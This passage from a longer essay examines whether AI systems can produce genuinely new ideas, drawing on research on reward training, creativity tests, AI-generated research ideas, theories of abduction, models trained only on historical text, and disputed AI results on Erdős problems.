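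### Whether training by reward adds new abilities

Reinforcement learning, or training by reward, might seem to avoid the problem because it can reinforce answers that no person wrote. AlphaGo, which improved by playing against itself, is an encouraging precedent. For language models, developers often use problems whose answers a program can check, such as those in mathematics and coding.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@k measures reliability when k is 1, and gives some idea of which problems the model can solve at all when k is in the hundreds.

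The two can move in opposite directions. In this made-up example, training makes one problem much easier and loses the other:

| | Problem A, each attempt | Problem B, each attempt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 1% | 5.5% | 96% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern across mathematics, programming and visual problems. Given 128 attempts at each problem in a set called Minerva, a 32-billion-parameter model solved around 9 percent more of them before reward training than after it. In another experiment, success on a single attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent during training, while success within 256 attempts fell.

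Lucky guesses could explain some of this, so the researchers read the reasoning behind answers to the hardest solvable problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the original model had answered 25 of the hardest, and at least one attempt contained sound reasoning for 24 of those. The original model also assigned high probability to the trained model's answers. The researchers concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding answers it could already produce, but does not give it new reasoning abilities. Learning from a stronger model's worked solutions, however, did extend what a model could solve.

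*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes a mechanism that would explain this limit. In a common training method, the model attempts each problem several times. Each attempt's score is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it scores about +2.65 and each failure about −0.38, so the successful attempt becomes more likely. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every score is zero, so the model learns nothing from the hardest problems, which it most needs to learn.

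The limit may not be permanent. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), the 2025 paper *ProRL* argues that longer training can enable a model to solve some problems that the original model could not solve even with many attempts. Cai and colleagues identified the problems a model failed, showed it a small number of worked solutions from a teacher, and then trained it by reward. Over three rounds, success within 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points compared with the original models, while ordinary reward training lowered it by half a point. This doesn't show that reward training alone produces anything new, because the teacher supplied some of the missing ideas.

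*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model can build new abilities by getting better at their parts. If a problem takes 30 steps and the model gets each step right half the time, it will complete all 30 about once in a billion attempts. If training on shorter problems raises its success on each step to 95 percent, it will complete all 30 about 21 percent of the time. Training has only made each step more reliable, but the model can now solve a problem it almost never could before. So the two sides may partly be describing the same process at different scales.

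Later work hasn't settled the matter. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small test on one 14-billion-parameter model. Training raised its first-attempt success by 2.1 points, but the original model solved more problems when both had 64 attempts. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) calls the question debated and cites Karan and Du, who nearly matched the results of reward training just by changing how they sampled from the original model. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) concludes that reward training sharpens what a model can already do and may produce new behaviour near the edge of its competence. Most of the detailed evidence comes from fairly small open models, so it may not carry over to the largest ones.

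Even the sceptical result supports premise 2 less than it seems to. Yue and colleagues found that the trained model's answers were within reach of the original model, but not that the original model copied its answers from the training text. Training that raises a model's success rate on a problem from one in a hundred attempts to nine in ten also makes the model much more useful to someone who gets only one try.

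### One chance in ten thousand

If a model very rarely produces a good idea, asking it many times may be enough. Ord discusses the most famous example, evolution. Three billion years ago all life was single-celled, and nothing in nature understood how to make an eye or a wing. Yet random changes to the letters of DNA could specify organisms unlike any that existed, and the environment determined which ones survived.

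Ord notes that language also works by combining symbols. He writes that someone could explain Darwin's theory using only words from the King James Bible, even though the theory goes beyond the ideas in the Bible.

What matters is how long it takes to find the right combination. If a model produces an idea with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in n attempts is

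1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

For an idea that a model produces once in 10,000 attempts on average, this gives:

| Attempts | Chance that the idea appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

Ten thousand attempts do not guarantee success, because the idea may turn up twice in one batch and not at all in the next. But a company can easily afford 30,000 attempts, and so can many individuals if the answers are short.

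The calculation requires that p is not zero, and in practice p must also be large enough for the idea to appear within a feasible number of attempts. Yue and colleagues point out that even choosing words completely at random would eventually produce correct reasoning, given an astronomical number of attempts. A model would almost certainly never produce an idea with a probability of one in 10²⁰. Common sampling settings also exclude the least likely words at each step, which can reduce a small probability to zero.

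Someone or something also has to recognise the good idea when it appears. Suppose one attempt in 10,000 produces a good idea, and a checker always accepts it but also wrongly accepts one bad idea in a thousand. The checker will then pass about ten bad ideas along with the good one. This may not matter if the goal is a working program, because the user can try all eleven. It matters a great deal if the goal is to deceive a bank's staff, because the first failed attempt may alert them.

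### Generating and checking

Google DeepMind built two systems on this principle. One of them, FunSearch, described in 2023, searches for short computer programs. People supply a simple starting program and a checker that scores how well a program does the job. The system puts a few of the best programs so far into a prompt, and a language model writes a new version. The checker runs it, discards it if it fails and stores it if it does well. This repeats, often for around a million programs. FunSearch found a mathematical construction larger than any previously known, and better rules for packing items into bins.

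AlphaEvolve, which followed in 2025, works on longer programs and uses stronger language models. Google reported that a rule it found for assigning jobs to machines in data centres recovers on average 0.7 percent of the company's worldwide computing resources.

These systems need fewer attempts than the sampling calculation implies, because they keep partial successes. Suppose a program needs two improvements, and the model makes each one once in a thousand attempts. It would make both at once about once in a million attempts. If the checker can detect the first improvement and the system builds on it, the search takes about 2,000 attempts on average. Building step by step fails when the first improvement has no benefit without the second.

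The results depend heavily on the checker, but also on the language model. The checker cannot write programs, and random changes to a program mostly produce one that doesn't run. The language model makes changes with enough chance of working to be worth testing. People set the problem and write the checker, but as with the early planners, that bears on premise 3.

So recombination can produce something new that works, at least when a good checker is available, and premise 2 is not true of all systems that learn. The premise could still be roughly true of models working without a checker.

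### What creativity tests measure

Researchers have tried to measure how creative language models are without a checker by giving them tests designed for people. One test, the Divergent Association Task, asks for ten nouns that are as different from each other as possible. Software represents each word as a list of numbers and measures how far apart the words are in meaning. Earlier studies found that some language models outscored people.

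*Beyond Divergent Creativity* (Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle, 2026) compared a range of models with two baselines that involve no creativity. The first was nouns picked at random from a dictionary database, and no family of models beat it at any setting tested. The second was the same models told explicitly to maximise their score on the test. Most families scored higher with this instruction than with the ordinary ones.

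This is a problem for the test, whatever we conclude about the models. A person who names very different things may be showing a flexible mind, but a random number generator can also pick very different things, so a high score from a machine means little, as does a low one.

The researchers therefore added a requirement of relevance. In their conditional version, the ten nouns must be very different from each other but all related to a cue word. For the cue "unity", one model's answers included "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". On this test the smaller model families often ranked as the most creative, while more advanced ones gave more appropriate but less novel answers, which the researchers suspect is an effect of training. However, finding related nouns is a very different task from devising a plan.

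The results of tests on longer work depend on who judges it. For *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026) collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by five language models, and had people rate them without knowing which were which. On a five-point scale, the human stories averaged 3.16 for creativity and the AI stories 3.27, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

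The automatic methods were poor at measuring creativity. A measure called the Creativity Index had a correlation of only 0.07 with people's ratings of creativity. A language model used as a judge gave every AI story full marks for creativity and the human stories slightly lower marks. Its ratings of how surprising the human stories were had almost no relation to the human raters' scores. Claims that rely on an AI judge's ratings of AI writing therefore deserve little trust.

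Some automatic measures work better on narrower tasks. In *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks*, Tan, Choy and colleagues (2026) had models suggest ten possible next steps for a problem, grouped the suggestions by meaning and measured how widely they spread. This measure agreed moderately well with people's judgments of which model had the broader range of ideas. Larger or newer models did not consistently have a broader range, and sometimes their range was narrower.

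*CreativeBench* (2026) tests models on programming problems and runs their answers to check whether they work. The strongest model it tested, Gemini 3 Pro, solved fewer than 60 percent of the problems on the first attempt. Larger models improved more at combining ideas than at exploring unusual solutions. This fits the view that models recombine learned patterns, but the difference is one of degree, since models do some of both.

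### Sameness across models

A model can write a good answer and still give nearly the same one every time. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues studied how much models repeat themselves and each other. In one example, 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, and most were variations on time as a river or a weaver.

Sameness makes rare ideas harder to find by sampling, because when most of the probability goes to a few answers, little is left for the rest. Sameness also limits how much someone gains by asking several models.

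Albalak, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) argue in *Creative Priming* that part of the problem is built into learning from success, because rewarding a model for an original answer makes that answer more likely, and so less original the next time. They trained a small model to write short guidance for each request, and rewarded it when the guidance led a separate model, which they left unchanged, to give varied, unusual and good answers.

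In 64 attempts per request, this produced an average of 22.8 answers that counted as new, good and different from one another. Two methods that directly trained the answering model averaged 16.4 and 7.6. The guidance also worked on four commercial models that were not involved in the training, increasing the number of distinct answers by a factor of 4.5 to 10. Software did the scoring, so the exact numbers are somewhat uncertain, given what Tutone and colleagues found. But it seems that the right text in the prompt is enough to make models produce many more ideas than they usually do.

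### Research ideas on paper and in practice

Research ideas resemble plans more than lists of nouns do, and experts can judge them. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto of Stanford University had 49 language technology researchers and a system built on a language model write project proposals on the same topics. Si's team put all the proposals into the same style, and 79 researchers reviewed them without knowing who or what had written them.

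The reviewers rated the AI ideas as more novel than the human ideas, with averages of 5.64 and 4.84 out of 10. The AI ideas seemed slightly less feasible, though that difference was not clear-cut. The system generated about 4,000 ideas on each topic, of which only around 200 were not duplicates.

Nagarajan and colleagues note that later studies disputed such results, reporting that language models tend to rephrase existing ideas. A reviewer who doesn't know the earlier work will mistake a rephrased idea for a new one. Lack of originality is a serious fault in a scientific idea, but a plan can work even if someone has thought of it before.

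Si, Hashimoto and Yang then tested the ideas in practice. For *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), 43 researchers each spent more than 100 hours carrying out a randomly assigned idea and wrote a short paper about the results. Other researchers reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas had come from. After the ideas were carried out, scores for the AI ideas fell much more than scores for the human ideas, including on novelty and effectiveness. The AI ideas lost their lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

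The models in these studies are about two years old, and newer ones may do better. But the drop suggests that a model can be better at producing ideas that impress experts than at telling which ones will work. The researchers who carried out the ideas could run experiments and adjust the details as they went, which may not be possible for someone acting on a plan that other people resist.

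## Whether machines can invent hypotheses and explanations

A research idea usually rests on a hypothesis about why something happens. Many sceptics accept that machines can deduce, generalise and recombine, but deny that they can perform abduction, the inference from a puzzling fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. This is the strongest version of premise 1 because it specifies a kind of reasoning that AI supposedly lacks.

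### Where Peirce thought new ideas come from

Peirce called abduction "the only logical operation which introduces any new idea" (quoted in Abe, Ando and colleagues, 2026, *Abductive Reasoning with Syllogistic Forms in Large Language Models*). In his view, deduction shows what must be the case, induction shows what actually is, and abduction only suggests what may be.

He later described abduction as follows. Someone observes a surprising fact, C. If a hypothesis, A, were true, C would not be surprising. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

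For example, if the kitchen floor is wet, and a burst pipe would make it wet, it is reasonable to suspect a burst pipe. But the pipe already appears in the second step, so the reasoner must have thought of it before applying the pattern. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made this objection in 1958. We can use Peirce's pattern to judge whether a guess is worth pursuing, but it doesn't explain how anyone comes up with the guess. *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on abduction in language models, notes that Peirce described abduction both as forming a hypothesis and as choosing one.

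Peirce argued that people must have an instinct for guessing, because there are far too many possible hypotheses for anyone to find a true one by chance. If so, guessing well depends on a tendency to favor useful hypotheses, and nothing in his argument implies that a machine could not acquire that tendency through training.

### Deutsch's argument

Deutsch has a more detailed argument that AI cannot create explanations. He set it out in *Creative Blocks*, a 2012 essay for the magazine *Aeon*, and in *Beyond Reward and Punishment* (2019). He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that scientists guess their theories and then try to refute them. Put together, the two essays argue that:

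- People guess explanations and do not derive them from data.
- Updating on evidence can adjust guesses or choose among them, but cannot produce a new one.
- If a programmer specifies the acceptable outputs in advance, nothing the program produces is new.
- A creative program therefore has to work differently, and nobody can write one without a theory of how creativity works, which we lack.

Deutsch argues that a computer can in principle carry out any process that a brain can, so he thinks the only obstacle to machines inventing hypotheses and explanations is our ignorance.

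Deutsch argues that data do not yield theories. He recalls that every date he saw for thousands of days began with 19, until one day the dates began with 20. Projecting the pattern would have given him the wrong prediction, but the change didn't surprise him, as he understood how calendars work. A critic could reply that a learner with more data would not be surprised either, because it would have seen other numbers roll over. Deutsch is still right that data never entail a theory, because many theories fit any set of observations. But this doesn't separate people from language models, since a language model's explanations don't follow logically from its training data either.

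### Updating and inventing

The claim about updating is easiest to see in Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities. For a hypothesis h and evidence e, it says

P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

where P(h) is the probability of the hypothesis before the evidence, P(e | h) is how probable the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(e) is how probable the evidence was overall.

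Suppose a doctor knows of two diseases that could explain a patient's illness. She gives the first a probability of 90 percent and the second 10 percent. She then notices a symptom that occurs in 1 percent of people with the first disease and 2 percent of people with the second. By Bayes' rule, her probabilities become about 82 and 18 percent.

If the patient has a disease that nobody has described, the doctor will never find it by using the rule, because it was not on the list and so had no probability to increase. She might suspect that something is missing, since the symptom had a probability of only 1.1 percent given the two diseases she knew about, but she can't use the rule to work out what it is. Deutsch is right that updating, by itself, only adjusts or chooses among existing guesses.

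But a program can have another part that makes the guesses. A language model can assign a probability to any text, so it doesn't need a stored list of hypotheses. If its vocabulary has 50,000 pieces, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts that are 100 pieces long. Nearly all are gibberish, but a few are good explanations that nobody has written down. A novelist also selects from the set of possible texts, so describing what the model does as selection doesn't rule out invention.

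The important question is how a guesser finds the few good candidates among so many. Deutsch accepts that people face this problem too, and describes the pursuit of understanding as a search through a space of ideas too large to search exhaustively. People narrow that search with what they have learned, including language, mathematics and earlier theories. So a machine's reliance on learned material doesn't by itself show that it can't invent explanations.

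### Recognising an explanation that nobody listed

Deutsch illustrates the claim about specified outputs with dark matter, the unseen matter that physicists infer from how galaxies move. If a programmer wanted a program to explain what dark matter is, and defined success with a list of acceptable explanations, the programmer would already have had to invent those explanations, so the program could add nothing.

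A programmer can specify a test for hypotheses instead of listing them. In the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus was straying from its predicted path. The French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier guessed that an unknown planet was pulling on it and calculated where that planet would have to be. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin pointed a telescope there and found Neptune within one degree of his prediction.

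A program could do a similar job by trying many orbits and masses for the unknown planet and scoring each by how well it explains the motion of Uranus. The person who writes the scoring rule doesn't need to know the answer, just as the person who gives a planner its goal doesn't need to know the plan.

Le Verrier then tried the same idea on Mercury, whose orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory of gravity predicts. The excess is about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. He proposed another unseen planet, later named Vulcan, and astronomers looked for it for decades, but it does not exist. In 1915 Albert Einstein explained the excess with general relativity, which treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. A program that searched only for unseen planets would never have found that explanation.

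The best part of Deutsch's case is his argument, in the 2019 essay, that a search for understanding has no predetermined objective, because objectives are themselves ideas that people create and improve as they go. He contrasts this with chess programs, which programmers have improved by confining the search ever more narrowly to moves that lead towards a fixed goal. He adds that there is no general test of whether an explanation is true.

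Still, Einstein relied on some existing standards. His theory had to agree with Newton's wherever Newton's worked, and he checked it against Mercury's orbit. Scientists change some standards while keeping others, and a language model can also propose new standards, not just new answers. Whether current models propose good ones is an empirical question that Deutsch's argument cannot settle.

### Whether we need a theory of creativity first

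Deutsch concludes that we need a theory of creativity before we can build a creative machine. In *Creative Blocks*, he compares hoping to build one without that theory to expecting skyscrapers to fly if we build them tall enough.

Human evolution is an awkward case for Deutsch because it produced creative minds without any theory of creativity, and his own account of it makes the difficulty worse. He argues that early humans gained almost nothing from innovation, since little changed within a lifetime, but that copying their elders' useful knowledge helped them survive. To copy someone who was cutting a groove in wood and gathering dry kindling, a child had to guess what each action was for, and the ability to make such guesses could later produce science.

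On Deutsch's account, selection for imitation produced general creativity as a by-product. Developers train language models to imitate human text, and predicting what a person will write next also sometimes requires guessing what that person is trying to do. This does not show that language models have become creative in the same way. Deutsch distinguishes imitation with understanding from "aping", which copies behaviour without grasping its purpose, and he wrote in 2019 that no AI at the time could imitate with understanding. But his account gives no reason to think that training by imitation could never produce creativity.

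### Larson's argument that abduction is a separate kind of inference

The computer scientist Erik Larson reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argues that deduction, induction and abduction cannot be reduced to one another. Early AI programs applied rules, which is deduction, and machine learning generalises from examples, which is induction. Larson argues that no combination of the two produces abduction, that even ordinary common sense depends on abduction, and that nobody knows how to program it.

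Peirce's beans show that abduction has its own logical form, but it is less clear how sharply it differs from induction in other respects. Salimi and colleagues point out that both reach conclusions that go beyond their premises and that new information can overturn. The philosopher Gilbert Harman argued in 1965 that generalising from examples is a special case of inferring the best explanation. If every swan we have seen is white, the best explanation may be that all swans are white. On Harman's view, a machine that generalises well is already doing a limited form of what Larson says it cannot do.

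The way a system learned also doesn't necessarily limit what it can do afterwards. Someone who learned chess only by watching games can still play it. Training a language model is inductive, but the training text contains many explanations, and learning to predict them may produce a system that can explain things too.

### Whether language models only appear to explain

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, accept that language models often produce good explanations, but deny that the models reach them by abduction. They describe language models as having a random process at the core that gives the appearance of abduction.

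Floridi's group gives the example of a driver who asks a model why a car might not start on a cold morning. The model suggests a weak battery or thickened oil, and ranks the battery as more likely. A mechanic might give the same answer, but the group argues that the mechanic understands cars, while the model was trained on many explanations of this kind and produces another that fits the pattern. The model also has no way to check its answer against the world or to recognize the gaps in its knowledge.

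They add that models tend to explain too much, usually offering a guess where a person might say that more information is needed. The experiment by Abe and colleagues gives some support for this. The researchers gave models a rule and an observation, and asked which of two statements was the better explanation, or whether neither was. In one problem, the rule is that everything made in a certain restaurant is spicy, and the observation is that some cakes were made there. It follows that the cakes are spicy, but that does not explain why they were made there, so the correct answer is "neither". Without examples, GPT-4 never chose "neither" when it was correct, and even after seeing eight worked examples it did so less than 3 percent of the time.

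That result is now mostly of historical interest. The experiment used a 2023 version of GPT-4 and limited each answer to ten tokens (words or parts of words), so no model could work through the problem before answering. Another model, Llama-3-70B, got 63 percent of these cases right after seeing examples.

The complaint about checking also applies less to an agent, which can test its guesses. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge this, but say that needing such additions proves their point. That seems too quick, because a detective also needs outside evidence and can still form hypotheses.

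The way they defend the claim has a more general problem. If a model does badly on a reasoning task, they take this as evidence that it does not reason. If it does better than people, they say it may have seen similar problems in training. They also acknowledge that a model's hypothesis may be identical to a person's. The claim could still be true, because it is about what happens inside the system, but we need some way to test it. One way is to study the system's internal workings, though Salimi and colleagues say such research on abduction is still at an early stage. The other is to find a task that a system should fail if it only imitates explanations.

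Floridi's group suggests one such task, changing a familiar puzzle in a way that no training example covers. They expect people to adapt and models to fail. This prediction is useful, but it is about how often models fail, so it can't show that they never succeed.

Like Runco's objection, the dispute matters little to the argument about threats, because a correct guess is just as useful to an intruder either way.

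### New results without new theories

Giorgio Franceschelli and Mirco Musolesi make a narrower claim in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*. They accept that agents already produce valuable, new and surprising results. But they say that agents usually produce them by induction or deduction, and cannot yet perform creative abduction, which they describe as inventing a new law to fit the evidence. They link this inability to the lack of hyperpolation that Ord described.

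Franceschelli and Musolesi's main example is a result in theoretical physics. GPT-5.2 simplified a series of expressions, found a pattern and proposed a general formula. Another version of the model reached the same formula and proved it. They consider this closer to induction than abduction, because the formula extends a pattern and does not introduce a new kind of explanation.

Philosophers have disagreed about whether even famous scientific discoveries involved inventing a hypothesis. Johannes Kepler worked through years of observations of Mars and concluded that the planet moves in an ellipse. John Stuart Mill thought Kepler had merely described the observations, while Charles Sanders Peirce thought Kepler's work was the greatest piece of abductive reasoning ever performed. If it is unclear whether Kepler extended a pattern or invented a hypothesis, it will also be unclear for many of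 AI's results.

*On the Creativity of AI Agents* attributes the limit to language models following the probabilities of human writing. That is a good reason to expect radical ideas to be rare, but a weaker reason to think they are impossible, because familiar words can express a radical theory, as in Ord's example of Darwin and the King James Bible.

Franceschelli and Musolesi admit that testing for transformational creativity may be an unsolvable problem. They expect people to recognise it only after the fact, when agents invent something like a new style of art or a new geometry. Such an invention could happen, but until it does, their claim about current agents fits the evidence, and we cannot tell whether the limit is permanent or such ideas are just rare, as they are among people.

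### What tests of abduction show

Researchers have built many smaller tests of abduction. Salimi and colleagues divide them into selection tests, which supply the candidate explanations, and generation tests, which do not. They ran 11 models on both kinds, and these are some of the best scores:

| Test | What the model has to do | Best model | Average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| ART (selection) | Choose the event that best connects two others | 87.2% | 91.4% |
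| DDXPlus (selection) | Rank possible diagnoses, with the right one in the top three | 98.7% | no figure |
| True Detective (selection) | Choose the solution to a long mystery | 42.9% | 47.0% |
| MuSR (selection) | Identify the murderer in a story | 68.0% | 92.1% |
| DDXPlus (generation) | Name three diagnoses, including the right one | 63.0% | no figure |
| AbductionRules (generation) | Supply the missing fact that explains an observation | 99.6% | no figure |
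| ProofWriter (generation) | Supply the missing fact that makes a conclusion provable | 21.5% | no figure |

The two DDXPlus rows are the clearest comparison because they cover the same medical cases. GPT-5.4 put the right diagnosis in its top three 98.7 percent of the time when it had a list of candidates and 63 percent of the time without one. This seems to support Deutsch's distinction between choosing a guess and making one.

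Part of the gap would appear even if the model were no worse at generating ideas, because a list makes lucky guesses easier. If the list had five candidates, a random ranking would put the right one in the top three 60 percent of the time. People also find it easier to recognise a name than to recall it.

The generation test doesn't measure invention in Deutsch's sense either, because all the diseases are already known. A model that names one correctly has recalled it and matched it to the case. The test therefore doesn't show whether a model could suspect a new disease, which was Deutsch's example in the TNO interview.

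Another test, UNcommonsense, comes a little closer. The model must explain an unlikely outcome, so the usual explanation will not work. In paired comparisons, GPT-5.4's explanations beat those written by ordinary people 84 percent of the time, and beat improved versions of those explanations 61.5 percent of the time. But language models judged several of the open-ended tests, and Tutone and colleagues found that such judges can be unreliable about creative writing. The ProofWriter score may also be misleadingly low, because a problem can have several good answers and the strict scoring may accept only one.

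Salimi and colleagues also collected results from three earlier studies that tested models on different kinds of reasoning. The median accuracy was about 80 percent on deduction, 42.5 percent on abduction and 28.8 percent on induction. Sceptics would predict the gap between deduction and abduction, but induction's lowest score is odd if machine learning is good at induction and lacks only abduction. The tasks differed in difficulty, so the medians are weak evidence of how well models handle each kind of reasoning. Salimi's group advises caution for similar reasons.

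On this evidence, models can produce explanations without being given a list to choose from, though their success varies greatly with the task. None of these tests requires an explanation that nobody has thought of before.

### Training a model on the past

In *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (2026), an interview with James Manyika, Google DeepMind's leader Demis Hassabis proposes a test of whether AI can invent a theory. An AI system would be trained only on knowledge from before 1910, to see whether it comes up with general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "For now, the answer is clearly no," he said. He thinks current systems can solve hard problems but lack "true creativity", by which he means the ability to come up with a hypothesis or conjecture worth exploring.

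The test avoids many of the other arguments' problems. The discovery would be new to the system, historians know what was available at the time, and physicists already know what a correct answer looks like. Nobody has to decide beforehand whether the system's reasoning counts as abduction.

A fair test of whether a model can invent a theory such as relativity needs a model trained from scratch on old text. An ordinary model told to pretend that the year is 1910 has already been trained on text about relativity. Modern models can also be bad at imitating the past. *Chronologic* (2026) reports that some models trained mostly on recent text do worse than random guessing at picking out authentic historical answers, because they assign higher probability to modern wording.

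Several now exist. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) compares some of them:

| Model | Parameters | Training text ends |
|---|---|---|
| Talkie-1930 | 13 billion | 1930 |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 1913 |
| GPT-1900 | 3.29 billion | 1900 |
| TimeCapsuleLLM | 1.2 billion | 1875 |

According to Machine Heart's *Can a Pre‑1930 Language Model Infer Einstein's Relativity?*, a team led by Alec Radford, David Duvenaud and Nick Levine built Talkie-1930. They measured the probability the model assigned to later events, tested it on computer programming, and compared it with a matching model trained on modern text. Despite the article's title, Talkie-1930 cannot be used for Hassabis's test, because general relativity was already famous by 1930.

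GPT-1900 is more relevant to whether machines can invent explanations. Its maker trained one version further on old physics texts, then used rewards to train it to reason about experiments that nineteenth-century physics could not explain, such as those on the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of that version, reports a score of 0.58 on the maker's own physics test and that a later version did better. It does not explain the scale, so the score is hard to interpret. Reasoning about why an old theory fails is also easier than inventing its replacement.

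### Leaks from the future

A historical model is useful for this test only if its training data contains no text written after its cutoff date. Later text is hard to exclude because a scan of an 1890 textbook may include a preface from 1925, and a library may have the wrong date on file. The standard GPT-1900 model "includes some post-1900 data", according to the page for *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, a new version trained without that data.

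One rough check for whether a model has seen text from after its cutoff is to compare how well it predicts earlier and later text. Researchers measure this in bits per byte, where a lower number means better prediction. *A Language Model from 1913* reports that Talkie-1930 needed 1.138 bits per byte for text from before its cutoff and 1.605 for text from after it, an increase of 41 percent. We would expect an increase if the model had not seen the later period. But these figures are averages over a lot of text, so they would not reveal a few stray pages about relativity in the training data, which might be enough to give the model the idea.

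Knowledge can also leak through the people who run the test. Physicists in 1910 had many unsolved problems and did not know which ones would overturn Newton's theory. Someone who asks a model to think about Mercury's orbit and the geometry of space has already identified an important problem and hinted at its solution. When a developer rewards a model for reasoning about experiments chosen because they turned out to be important, that choice also gives the model information that physicists at the time did not have.

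### What passing or failing would mean

The difficulty of the test depends on the cutoff date. The training text of another model, *GPT-1905*, ends just before Einstein published special relativity, his earlier theory about space, time and motion. That text covers Max Planck's early work and Hendrik Lorentz's theory of the electron, which contained some of the equations that Einstein would use. Special relativity is a smaller step from the physics of that time than from the physics of 1875.

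The language of the training data also matters. GPT-1905 and Talkie-1930 learned from English texts, but Einstein's 1907 paper on gravity and acceleration was in German, and the mathematicians who developed the tools he needed for general relativity published their main account of them in French. A model trained only on English books might lack material that was available to Einstein.

These models are also weak by current standards. On the knowledge questions in *Chronologic*, the version of Talkie-1930 trained to follow instructions scored 22.6, while Gemini 3.7 Flash, a modern model, scored 98.2. There is much less text from before 1910 than there is today, so present methods may not be able to produce a historical model as capable as the best current ones.

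If a clean model produced general relativity, that would refute the claim that AI cannot invent explanations. A failure would show much less, because nearly every physicist alive in 1910 also failed to produce it, even though they could all form hypotheses.

A smaller discovery might therefore be a better test of ordinary abduction and closer to what a planner needs. A plan against people who resist may depend on guessing why a password has stopped working or why a guard has changed his route, but it rarely depends on a new theory of physics. Salimi and colleagues note that debugging software has a strong abductive element, although programmers rarely describe it that way. The cause of a crash may be a mistake that nobody has made in quite that form before, so it won't be on any list of known causes.

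So premise 1 is false if it means that current AI can only choose from explanations people have supplied. Current AI may still be unable to produce a theory as original as general relativity.

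## What AI results in mathematics show about originality

A fair test of whether a model can rediscover relativity is hard to design, because people have known the answer for a century. Mathematics has thousands of precise questions that nobody has answered. If a model proves the answer to one, the result is new, and mathematicians can check whether the proof is right.

### Checking a proof and finding one

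A proof is strictly a deduction, because each step follows from the steps before it. But the axioms don't determine which steps to take. Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes starts with any finite list of primes, multiplies them together and adds 1. The list 2, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 gives 30,031. Dividing this by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1, so its prime factors (59 and 509) must be missing from the list. Each step is easy to check, but the rules of arithmetic don't show that multiplying the primes and adding 1 is the way to start.

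Trying every possible proof of a hard theorem would take far too long, so a system that finds one needs good guesses about where to look.

Computers can check proofs. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, a small program called the kernel tests every step against fixed logical rules. As Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains, programmers have written the kernel several times in different languages, and it applies its rules literally, whereas a language model works statistically, so using one to check the other is not circular. People still have to confirm that the statement typed into Lean is the one they care about. Lean also does not check whether someone has already proved it.

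If a model proves a new theorem, it is hard to hold both premises 1 and 2. If the model only derived and recombined, then doing so can produce a new route to a goal, which is most of what premise 2 denies. If it needed something more, premise 1 is false. The sceptic's best reply is that the result was not new, or that people supplied the important part. To test that reply, we need to know who chose the problem, which methods already existed, what specialists considered new, and whether anyone has checked the result.

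### Old solutions to Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, wrote that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website listing the problems, called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. His site listed a problem as open if he did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. Weil's post soon disappeared.

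Lean would not have caught this mistake, because the old proofs may have been correct. Catching it required knowing the literature.

In January 2026 a startup called Harmonic announced that its system Aristotle had solved an Erdős problem with help from GPT-5.2 Pro. Exame (2026) describes a dispute over the solution's novelty, not its correctness. Some scientists saw a sign that AI could have its own ideas, while others said the solution relied on known methods and earlier human work. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal-winning mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles, compared AI to a clever student who has memorised everything for the exam but lacks a deep understanding. (Exame also says Weil's claim was about GPT-5.2 Pro, but it was about GPT-5.)

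Most papers by human mathematicians rely on known methods, so it is a weak objection that this result does too. But that reliance does place the result well below the discoveries Deutsch had in mind. Storyboard18 reported that several other Erdős problems had recently moved from "open" to "solved" with some credit to AI. The AI had made progress by itself on some and had helped with others by finding earlier work.

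### Points one unit apart

The first result that impressed many specialists came in May 2026. It concerns a question Erdős asked in 1946: among n points on a flat sheet, how many pairs can be exactly one unit apart?

A 10-by-10 grid of points with unit spacing has 180 pairs that are exactly one unit apart. Shrinking the grid until points five steps apart along a row or column are one unit apart raises the count to 268, because points three columns and four rows apart are also separated by that distance (3² + 4² = 5²). In larger grids, some distances arise in even more ways, and the number of such pairs per point keeps rising, but extremely slowly.

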